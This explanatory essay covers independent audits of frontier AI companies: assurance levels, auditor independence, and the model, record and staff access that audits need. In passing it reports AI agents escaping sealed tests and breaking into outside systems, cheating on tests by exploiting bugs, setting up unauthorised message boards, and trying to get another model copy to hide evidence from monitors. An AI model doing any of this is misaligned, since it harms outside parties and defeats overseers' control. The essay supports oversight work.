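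Parts that are safe on their own may be unsafe together. A company can reasonably ask a model to attack computers in a sealed test network, and a gap in the network's isolation would matter little if the model had no reason to attack anything. But Claude models got into outside organisations' systems from cybersecurity tests that Anthropic had meant to seal off, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. To catch such problems in advance, an auditor has to test the model, its instructions and its surroundings as one system.

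Finally, a company that protects its product well may still protect its internal systems badly. Customers might face strict logins and usage limits while the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, sit on a poorly guarded server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the company's filters. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential material about the company's AI technology. Attacking Google's public products would not have revealed that an employee could do this.

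To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to treat the whole company as the subject, covering its models, software, computing hardware and decision-making. A single audit can still concentrate on one part if the auditor explains what the conclusion leaves out. The auditor also needs to be free to widen the scope when something unexpected turns up. Tom's Guide notes that companies have kept considerable control over which risks outsiders investigate under the voluntary arrangements of 2026.

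### Models used only inside the company

Staff may run an unreleased model with fewer filters and give it access to source code and computing clusters. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, were internal and were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

An audit tied to product launches would miss models that developers use internally but have not released. The Future of Life Institute's index recommends evaluating the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use, so the start of that use is a sensible trigger for an audit. SB 53 already requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

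The auditor also needs a list of every model in use, with its users, permissions and safeguards. The auditor should check this list against a separate source, as with a ballot manifest. Records of computing use are a good choice, because a large training run that appears in them but not on the list needs an explanation.

Outside researchers have already examined some internal systems. In October 2026, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The two researchers found several new weaknesses.

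### The four AI Assurance Levels

The table sets out the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose. They offer the cost figures as loose estimates, and their readiness forecasts date from January 2026.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | A few weeks to a few months | Several months or more | Several years | Continuous |
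| **Access** | Black-box (outputs only), with filters on or off; selected documents | Grey-box (some internals); samples of logs; computing records; staff in several departments | White-box (all internals, including weights); any system or decision | Tamper-evident logs; sites and staff at short notice |
| **Methods** | Auditor's own tests; limited red-teaming; a few interviews | Rerunning some company tests; extensive red-teaming; checking that the tested model is the deployed one | Automated monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware checks; surprise inspections; several independent teams |
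| **Can detect** | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Sloppiness; selective reporting of results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| **Cannot detect** | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; concealment | Problems outside the sample; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampering in the hardware supply chain | Entirely new methods of evasion |
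| **Estimated cost** | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| **Readiness** | Possible now | Early to mid-2026 | Perhaps early 2027 | Perhaps late 2027 |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. For example, a company might claim that nobody outside its staff used a model without its biology filters. An AAL-1 auditor would test the filters but would largely accept the company's word that they were on for everyone. An AAL-2 auditor would sample the logs and would find unfiltered traffic from contractors if the sample included any. An AAL-3 auditor, who continuously monitors every deployment, should notice the traffic soon after it started. An AAL-4 auditor should be able to catch it even if the company had falsified the logs. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 for international agreements,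 such as an AI safety deal between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

The level of assurance describes how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3, with great confidence, that a developer's safeguards are poor.

### Limited and reasonable assurance in accounting

The levels build on an older distinction in accounting between limited and reasonable assurance. In a review, which gives limited assurance, accountants mostly question managers and look for inconsistent figures. They conclude that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong, meaning wrong enough to affect a reader's decisions. In a full audit, which gives reasonable assurance, they also examine documents, seek confirmation from outsiders such as banks, and state a positive opinion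 that the accounts are fair. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. Large US companies typically get a review each quarter and an audit once a year.

The sample conclusions that Brundage and colleagues wrote for AAL-1 and AAL-2 follow the same pattern. In the AAL-1 sample, the auditor finds "no evidence" in three weeks that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. In the AAL-2 sample, the auditor reproduces the company's own tests and confirms that it followed its release procedure. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not accept AAL-1 work as an audit.

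AAL-2 still falls short of reasonable assurance in how it handles deception. Financial auditors must plan their work to find material misstatements, whether caused by error or fraud, although they often miss well-hidden fraud. An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. In this respect, reasonable assurance is closer to AAL-3, which nobody could yet provide when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

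### Choosing a level

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They suggest, as an illustration, that a leading developer might be one that produced a system within the past year that was no more than three months behind the state of the art. They favor higher levels where a mistaken audit would do more harm or where companies have strong reasons to cut corners.

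A rough calculation suggests that cost is a weak argument against AAL-2 for these companies. Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being false, and moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 raises the chance of detecting a false claim by 30 percentage points. The AAL-2 audit then has a 6% chance of catching a false claim that AAL-1 would have missed. If it costs $700,000 more, it pays for itself if catching that claim prevents about $12 million of harm. The harms that concern AI auditors, such as a biological attack, could be thousands of times greater. The detection figures are invented, but they would have to be far too optimistic to reverse the result. The shortage of qualified auditors and companies' reluctance to share secrets are more serious obstacles.

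### Do the labels give weak audits false authority?

Critics could reasonably worry that an official-sounding label will make a limited audit look thorough. Financial auditors have long faced a similar problem, because the public often takes a clean audit as proof that there was no fraud. A company could advertise an "AAL-1 audit" to customers who don't know that the auditor mostly took the company's word. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs made a related complaint about METR's six-person team at Anthropic, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. In his experience of security audits, two people find real problems in the areas they have time to reach, and the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance".

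The levels also have no detection probability attached. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 claims are false. Suppose AAL-1 auditors catch and report 60% of honest mistakes but only 5% of deliberate deceptions. If 180 of the false claims are honest mistakes, about 10% of the claims that pass will be false. If only 100 are honest mistakes, about 14% of the claims that pass will be false. The label would be the same in both cases, so a reader could not use it to tell which error rate applied.

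Supporters can answer that audits without labels are worse, since readers then have to guess what the auditor assumed. That is a good argument for including the "cannot detect" row of the table, which is more informative than the number. A report that gives the level without that list is more likely to be misunderstood in the way critics fear. Nobody has the authority to stop an auditor from claiming a higher level than the work deserves, either. Real audits also do not always fit one level, since an auditor may have deep access but too little time to use it.

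### What auditors had reached by late 2026

Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first examples of AAL-1, although the review predates the scale. METR read the unredacted report and a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, sent written questions and interviewed key employees.

A review can reach a negative conclusion even if it covers only one section of a report. In May 2026, METR examined the section on AI-driven research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, and METR considered the sample too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. METR has since published reviews of two sections of the August report.

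Outside evaluators gained much deeper access in the autumn. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has promised four outside groups access to unfinished models, source code, training data and staff, depending on what each project needs. One of them, Apollo Research, will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error.

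This access matches much of what AAL-2 requires and, in places, exceeds it. But neither company assigned an AAL to the work in its announcement, and the OpenAI groups had not yet reported when the agreements were announced. METR's published reviews each cover one argument or one system, whereas an AAL-2 auditor would also examine the company's broader practices. AAL-2 therefore looks feasible, roughly as forecast, but none of these reviews is a complete example of an AAL-2 audit.

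Biological risk is getting a lighter check. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report. Reuters reports that SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish.

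## Choosing the auditor and protecting its independence

A company under audit usually chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor that wants the next contract has a reason to search less thoroughly, which makes it less likely to find problems, and to soften its findings, which makes readers less likely to learn of the problems it does find. An AI evaluator that refuses payment still faces some of this pressure, because it depends on the developer for access to unreleased models and internal records.

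### How auditors lose their independence

Clients who can shop around may look for a lenient auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans together and paid credit-rating agencies to grade them. The policy analyst Keller Scholl recounts in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if someone at an agency thought a bundle did not deserve the top grade, the bank would go to a more compliant competitor. Agencies lost business immediately if they were strict but were not penalized for leniency until years later.

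Auditors who depend on repeat business face a similar pressure even when the client has no rival auditor in mind. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in an interview with CNBC (2026) whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report. An unpaid evaluator may fear that the developer will refuse its next request for access. In one encouraging case, METR criticised part of Anthropic's risk report in May 2026, and Anthropic still gave it much deeper access that autumn. But Anthropic was by then under heavy public pressure to let outsiders in, and might have acted differently without it.

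An auditor that also sells consulting to a developer could lose that income, as well as the audit fee, if it reports problems. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it as a consultant. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that the firm ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. Consultants may also end up checking their own advice. A firm that helped a developer design its filters, for example, would be a poor choice to test them.

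Individual auditors can also have conflicts of interest. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some of the people qualified to assess AI models will come from the companies that build them, and that former employees usually cannot sell their shares straight away. If an assessor holds $2 million of a developer's shares and a bad report would cut the price by 5%, publishing it would cost the assessor $100,000. Assessors may also hope to work for the developer later.

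### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether different incentives produce more honest audits comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative to letting plants hire their own auditors. The researchers moved about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, to a new system, while the rest went on hiring auditors as before. They assigned each plant in the new system an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool, so a plant could neither pick a lenient auditor nor withhold payment from a strict one. Independent technical staff then repeated the measurements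 at a random sample of plants, a step known as a back-check. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits, although true emissions were typically higher. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. So for every 100 plants, at least 52 of the 93 clean reports were false, or 56%. A regulator who ignored the reports and assumed each plant had a 59% chance of exceeding the limit would have been almost as well informed.

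Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. If that reduction applied evenly to particulates, about 10 of the 59 offenders would get a clean report, and about 20% of clean reports would be false. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the incentives made the difference, since the auditors' skill and character were the same in both.

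The plants' emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the differences between plants. Operators had more reason to cut pollution once they could no longer count on a false clean report.

### Would the same changes work for AI?

The experiment is strong evidence that letting firms choose and pay their own auditors can corrupt audits, and that better incentives can fix much of the problem. But Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. A developer that adopted central payment without back-checks would probably not get the full effect, because its auditors would still risk little by doing careless work.

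Back-checks were also easier in Gujarat than they would be in AI, because a second team could put an instrument in the same chimney and compare the numbers. In an AI audit, a second team could similarly rerun a test or re-examine a sample of monitoring logs. It would be harder to check whether an auditor was right to find a safety argument persuasive, since two honest experts might disagree. Paying auditors for agreeing with the second team on such questions would encourage them to guess what it would say.

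Random assignment requires enough similarly capable auditors. CNBC reported in October 2026 that METR, one of the best-known evaluators, had fewer than 50 full-time staff. Few groups have comparable experience with frontier models, so random assignment could easily give a developer a much weaker auditor.

The Gujarat plants also answered to a regulator that could penalise them, whereas a developer under a voluntary audit may face only bad publicity. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators falsify results as Gujarat's auditors did, so reform could achieve less than it did there.

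### Comparing the remedies

Under pooled funding, companies don't pay their auditors directly. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading AI company pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimated in 2025 that this would be roughly $10 million to $50 million for a top company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Even $10 million would cover several audits at AAL-2. However, companies could threaten to stop contributing if they disliked the results. A compulsory levy would prevent that. Governments could also pay for audits out of general taxation, but then a hostile administration could cut the budget.

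When a third body assigns auditors, as in Gujarat, whoever pays for the audit cannot shop around for an auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest the milder measure of standardizing the terms of engagement, so that companies cannot bargain them down by playing auditors off against each other. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships. Disclosure is easy, but readers must still work out how much a conflict of interest affected the findings.

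Revenue caps limit how much an auditor can depend on one client. The international ethics code for accountants, for example, sets a threshold of 15% of a firm's fees from a single listed client. A firm that stays above it must take precautions and, after five years, normally give up the client. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay under 15%. Only six companies signed the White House accord, so an auditor that earned equal fees from all of them would get almost 17% from each. Specialist evaluators would therefore need grants or other customers. A large consulting firm would easily stay under the threshold, but it is also the kind of auditor most likely to have other business with the developer.

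Cooling-off periods restrict moves between auditors and the companies they audit. US law makes members of a financial audit team wait a year before taking a senior finance job at the client. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods in both directions between AI companies and auditors. In such a small field, these would keep people with useful knowledge out of audits. Someone who left a developer last month knows where its problems are likely to be, but much of that knowledge will be out of date a year later. One compromise would let former employees audit other developers immediately, provided they sell or give up any shares that create a conflict.

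Koivula and Tlaie also recommend rotating assessors after a set period, as listed companies in the United Kingdom must do with their auditors. A new assessor has no long relationship to protect, but has to learn the company's systems from scratch.

Another approach is to audit the auditors. After Enron's collapse, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar non-profit for AI, which would set standards subject to government approval and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Its inspectors could redo part of an audit, as back-checkers did in Gujarat. This would put pressure on lenient auditors even if companies still chose and paid them. But the inspectors would need to see the same confidential evidence as the auditor, and would have to be independent themselves.

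These measures do little to reduce the auditor's dependence on the developer for access unless someone can also require the developer to provide access. Otherwise, a developer can accept an auditor it did not choose and then give that auditor very little to examine.

### Should private auditors compete?

Fathom, a US non-profit, wants governments to license private verifiers that compete for developers' business. The government would set the safety outcome that developers must achieve, and verifiers would work out how to test for it. Fathom (2026) argues that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to write good tests into law, but competing verifiers can keep improving their methods. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, follows this model.

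Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, accepts that competition without supervision would be dangerous. He told CNBC that verifiers who depended on large AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. In his view, government oversight prevents this.

Scholl doubts that licensing would be enough, because the credit-rating agencies had official approval too. He argues that developers would choose whichever verifier met the minimum rules fastest and most cheaply. Punishment for lax verification might be slow or light. The accountants for FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of $745,000, and governments hesitate to put a large accounting firm out of business when so few are left. Customers might not demand strict verification either. Building buyers want the fire code met because they could lose the building, but much of the harm from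 an AI disaster could fall on people who never bought the product.

Fathom's best answer is the threat of losing the licence, and a rough calculation shows when that would work. Suppose leniency earns a verifier an extra $5 million a year, and its licence is worth $50 million. If the government revokes the licence only after a disaster, and the chance of one is 1% a year, leniency has an expected cost of $500,000 a year, so the verifier still profits from it. Now suppose an inspector repeats a random fifth of the verifier's audits each year and would recognise leniency in any it checked. If being caught in one lenient audit is enough to lose the licence, even one such audit a year has an expected cost of $10 million, which is more than leniency earns. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the government should revoke licences for bad work before it leads to a disaster. Fathom's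 own description of the bill has the government acting when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field", which could be too late for catastrophic risks.

Scholl also considers random assignment, which reformers discussed for the rating agencies, but objects that it would remove the competition that is supposed to drive better methods. Random assignment would end competition for clients, but the body that assigns the work could send more of it to verifiers who did well on back-checks or who found flaws that an inspector had hidden in a test model. Verifiers would then compete on accuracy. It would be difficult, though, to score them fairly on claims that nobody can yet test reliably.

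Freedman has argued that independent verifiers could "insulate the facts" about AI from political decisions. Scholl replies that good evidence of vaccine safety did not keep vaccines out of politics. This is a fair warning about what audits can achieve, but legislators would still be better off having reliable facts when they debate AI.

### The promises to embed evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Within a week, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter setting out minimum conditions for independence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that the signatories wanted evaluators that frontier AI companies do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with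 those companies, and whose pay does not depend on their findings.

Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on the day the letter appeared. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, which it justified by the urgency of the work, but it said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

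Accenture also has a large commercial interest in Anthropic's success. Under a deal announced in December 2025, Accenture was to train 30,000 consultants to help businesses adopt Claude, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Accenture had made a similar deal with OpenAI days earlier. A report that damaged confidence in Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Anthropic says Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will improve the evaluations, and that may well be true, but the arrangement appears to fail the letter's condition on other business, much as Arthur Andersen's work for Enron would have.

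METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although developers have given it access and tokens (free use of their models). CNBC reported that METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. METR plans to use its own money for its work at Anthropic. Critics, including David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That rules out the most direct financial conflict, but other donors could still own shares in a developer. A list of major donors and their holdings would address the criticism more fully.

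OpenAI named its first four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, on 16 November. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published its main terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It takes no payment for its six-week project, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve each member of the team. OpenAI has good reasons to screen people who will work in its offices, and Transluce says the screening covers security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. But OpenAI could also use this power to keep out a known critic, so assessors should disclose any rejections. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI granted or declined. It can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is a useful check on managers, but it is still part of the organisation being assessed.

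Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, looks more like a contractor, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the idea down. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but readers have less reason to treat it as an independent check.

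Critics argue that OpenAI has kept too much control. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that the company could set different terms for each assessor and had the final say over much of what they would investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but some of the assessors have made similar points. Altman had promised access comparable to an employee's, and Transluce says it does not have that. By early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's four-month project, and Apollo's head of research said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one ..." (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026)). OpenAI says that embedded assessments have no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

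### The OpenAI dismissals and staff who talk to auditors

Employees often know about problems that do not appear in any document. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and two of them linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak said the company told him orally, without giving details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Mikita Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property.

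The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. It says all three fired researchers broke its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said its investigation had found more than the researchers described in their public letter. It declined to discuss individual cases, so outsiders cannot tell whose account is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, but it could also use that power against people who were candid with an auditor.

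The dismissals could weaken later audits even if OpenAI's account is correct. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. Suppose three employees know about a hidden problem, and each independently has a 50% chance of telling an auditor. The auditor then has about an 88% chance of hearing about it. If fear reduces each person's chance to 10%, the auditor's chance falls to about 27%.

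OpenAI's policy on raising concerns prohibits retaliation and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission and the California attorney general. METR and Apollo are private organisations, so an employee who speaks to them cannot rely on that right.

Apollo's agreement also limits informal conversations. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before discussing anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This helps OpenAI protect its secrets, but it could also let managers learn which employees came forward. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people.

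An auditor could reduce the risk to employees by choosing some interviewees at random, so that managers could not assume that anyone who met the auditor had volunteered. The company could state in writing beforehand what staff may share, to avoid disputes over what counts as a leak. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel through which assessors can report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. To give employees similar protection, someone outside the company's management could review any dismissal that involved contact with an auditor.

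## Getting access to models, documents and staff

An auditor with no ties to a company can still miss a false claim if the company controls what the auditor sees. The auditor needs access to the model to check claims about its behaviour, and access to records and staff to check claims about what the company did.

| Claim | Access that can test it | What the public product alone would show |
|---|---|---|
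| The filters stop dangerous requests | The released version, the filters' scores and a list of known weaknesses | Whether the auditor's own attacks got through |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | A version without safeguards, raw reasoning, fine-tuning and several weeks | Whether the filtered version helped the testers |
| The model does not deliberately underperform on tests | Raw reasoning, activations and training records | Very little, since a low score looks the same either way |
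| The company monitored every training run | Computing records and monitoring logs | Nothing |
| An incident was a one-off | Incident records, full transcripts and the models involved | Almost nothing |
| Leaders weighed the safety team's objections before release | Decision records and interviews | Nothing |

### Why outputs alone are not enough

Early outside evaluators of leading models mostly sent prompts and read the replies, which researchers call black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case that such access is not enough for a rigorous audit.

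Their main argument is that nobody can test every prompt. Suppose an auditor tries 10,000 randomly chosen prompts and gets no harmful replies. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a product that handles 100 million similar prompts a day would give 30,000 harmful replies. Black-box testers also can't separate the model from the filters around it, so they may not know which of the two stopped a request. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

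*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. A model's replies are direct evidence of how it behaves, whereas a document may describe an older version or something the company only intended to do. An auditor who read every document but never ran the model could miss that a filter had been left off. This is a good reason to keep testing outputs, but it does not answer the objection that such tests miss rare failures.

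The technical advantage of seeing inside a model depends on the type of model. With an image model, an attacker who has the internals can calculate how to change each pixel to cause a mistake. This is harder with text, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models, including prompts written by people, are competitive with attacks that use the internals. But the two approaches find different failures. Searches that use a model's internals have produced apparent gibberish that defeats its safeguards and that a human tester would be very unlikely to think of.

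### What deeper access to the model adds

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes what evaluators gain from each additional kind of access.

Many models write out their reasoning before they reply, but developers often show users only a summary. An auditor who can read the raw text has a better chance of telling whether a model was unable to do a task or chose not to. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to its raw reasoning and saw the model reasoning about the test environment. Raw reasoning can still mislead, because a model may leave out its real motives, especially if its developer has penalised it for suspicious-looking thoughts. METR gave OpenAI credit for avoiding such training, but an auditor would need training records to confirm that the company had avoided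 it.

When a model refuses a dangerous request, the auditor learns that its safeguards worked on that prompt, but not what the model could do if someone bypassed them. Developers can supply a version without refusal training and switch off the filters. The auditor can use that version to estimate the worst case and the public version to test the safeguards. OpenAI gave METR both versions of Sol.

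Output probabilities are the chances a model assigns to each possible next piece of text. If a model has a 1-in-100,000 chance of giving a particular harmful reply, an auditor would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An auditor with access to the output probabilities can instead write out the reply and calculate its chance directly. The calculation covers only that exact wording, and a harmful reply can be worded in many ways.

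Fine-tuning means training the model further on the auditor's own examples. Safety training can hide an ability without removing it, and Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safeguards. If an auditor still can't bring out a dangerous ability after fine-tuning, that is much better evidence that the ability is absent than a failure to bring it out without fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, the auditor also can't say much about what someone who stole the weights could do with them. The examples must not teach the model the ability, though, or a positive result would be little evidence that the model already had it.

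With access to a model's weights and activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt), an auditor can test what information from the prompt is present in the activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. The auditor can train a simple classifier to tell from the activations whether a user has mentioned being conservative or liberal. If the classifier can't, the model is probably not tailoring its answers to users' politics. An auditor who could read only the replies would have to keep collecting examples. But a classifier may also fail because it is badly designed, and these methods are still immature.

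Charnock and colleagues found that researchers had used full internal access to study open models, but no outside evaluator had yet done the same with a closed model. Goodfire's work at OpenAI may change that.

### What records and staff can reveal

Company documents let an auditor check the reasoning behind a safety claim. For its critical review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR received a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). But an auditor who only reads a description of a test can't confirm that the company ran the test as described.

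The auditor needs the test logs, including failed and unpublished attempts. With these, the auditor could discover that a company ran a test ten times and reported only the three most reassuring results. Training logs and computing records let the auditor check the company's list of models. Records of the training data can help the auditor decide which abilities to test for. For example, if the company says it removed material about dangerous viruses, an auditor who can search the data can look for any that the filter missed.

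Incident records show how models behave in real use. OpenAI told METR about incidents involving Sol, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught these, but warned that if a later model showed fewer incidents, it might have become better at evading the monitors. Testers who see only the model before its release can't tell whether it misbehaves less or evades monitoring better, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

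Decision records include minutes, approval emails and the messages in which staff raised concerns. An approval dated before the tests finished would disprove a claim that leaders considered the final results before giving approval. Without these records, an auditor may know what the company decided but cannot tell whether it followed its own process.

Interviews can reveal information an auditor did not know to ask for. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers examined how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and the parties agreed not to examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. But several of the nine OpenAI researchers interviewed said the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. An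 auditor should check such statements against records where possible, since staff can misremember or know only part of what happened.

### Time, computing power and technical help

Outside evaluators had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In a few days, a team can run tests it already has, but it may not have time to fix a faulty test or build the tools a model needs for long tasks. A low score could then be due more to rushed testing than to a weak model.

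Faulty tests can greatly change a result, as METR found when it tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Sol often exploited bugs in the tests. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted this cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted it as success. METR considered neither figure robust. To get a better one, testers would need to repair the tasks and run them again, which takes more time with the model.

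Developers can fairly object to long tests, which can delay a release and tie up staff. The model may also change during testing, and the auditor then has to establish how far the results apply to the version users get.

Extra time can give investigators access to more records, as it did in the Hugging Face investigation. METR's team planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but returned twice and spent six days there in total. On the first two visits, it had only about 285 transcripts of the agents' work. After it pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300.

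The team also needed a lot of computing power. OpenAI first let it process 40 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute, and eventually raised the limit to 400 million. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was 5 million, reading them all once would take about 2.7 hours at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last. METR used about $400,000 of free credits in the six days, more than the low estimate for the cost of an entire AAL-1 audit. It still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time.

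Technical help can be just as important. At first, OpenAI's cybersecurity filters interfered with the model METR was using to analyse the hack. OpenAI switched the filters off for the team, which METR described as crucial to its work.

### What companies grant now

Charnock and colleagues group these kinds of access into three levels, AL1 to AL3. These levels describe what the company hands over, whereas AI Assurance Levels describe how confident the auditor can be.

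| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Outputs, raw reasoning, versions without safeguards | Fine-tuning, output probabilities, filter scores | Activations, gradients (how small internal changes affect the output), full access to filters |
| **Information** | System prompt, list of safeguards, summary of internal results | Detailed test methods and settings | Full internal reports, details of training data, filter thresholds |
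| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

They argue that leading developers could already provide AL2 without serious security risks. The access METR listed for Sol in June 2026 was closer to AL1. It included raw reasoning, a version without safeguards and written answers to questions from METR's earlier pilot with four companies, but not fine-tuning or output probabilities.

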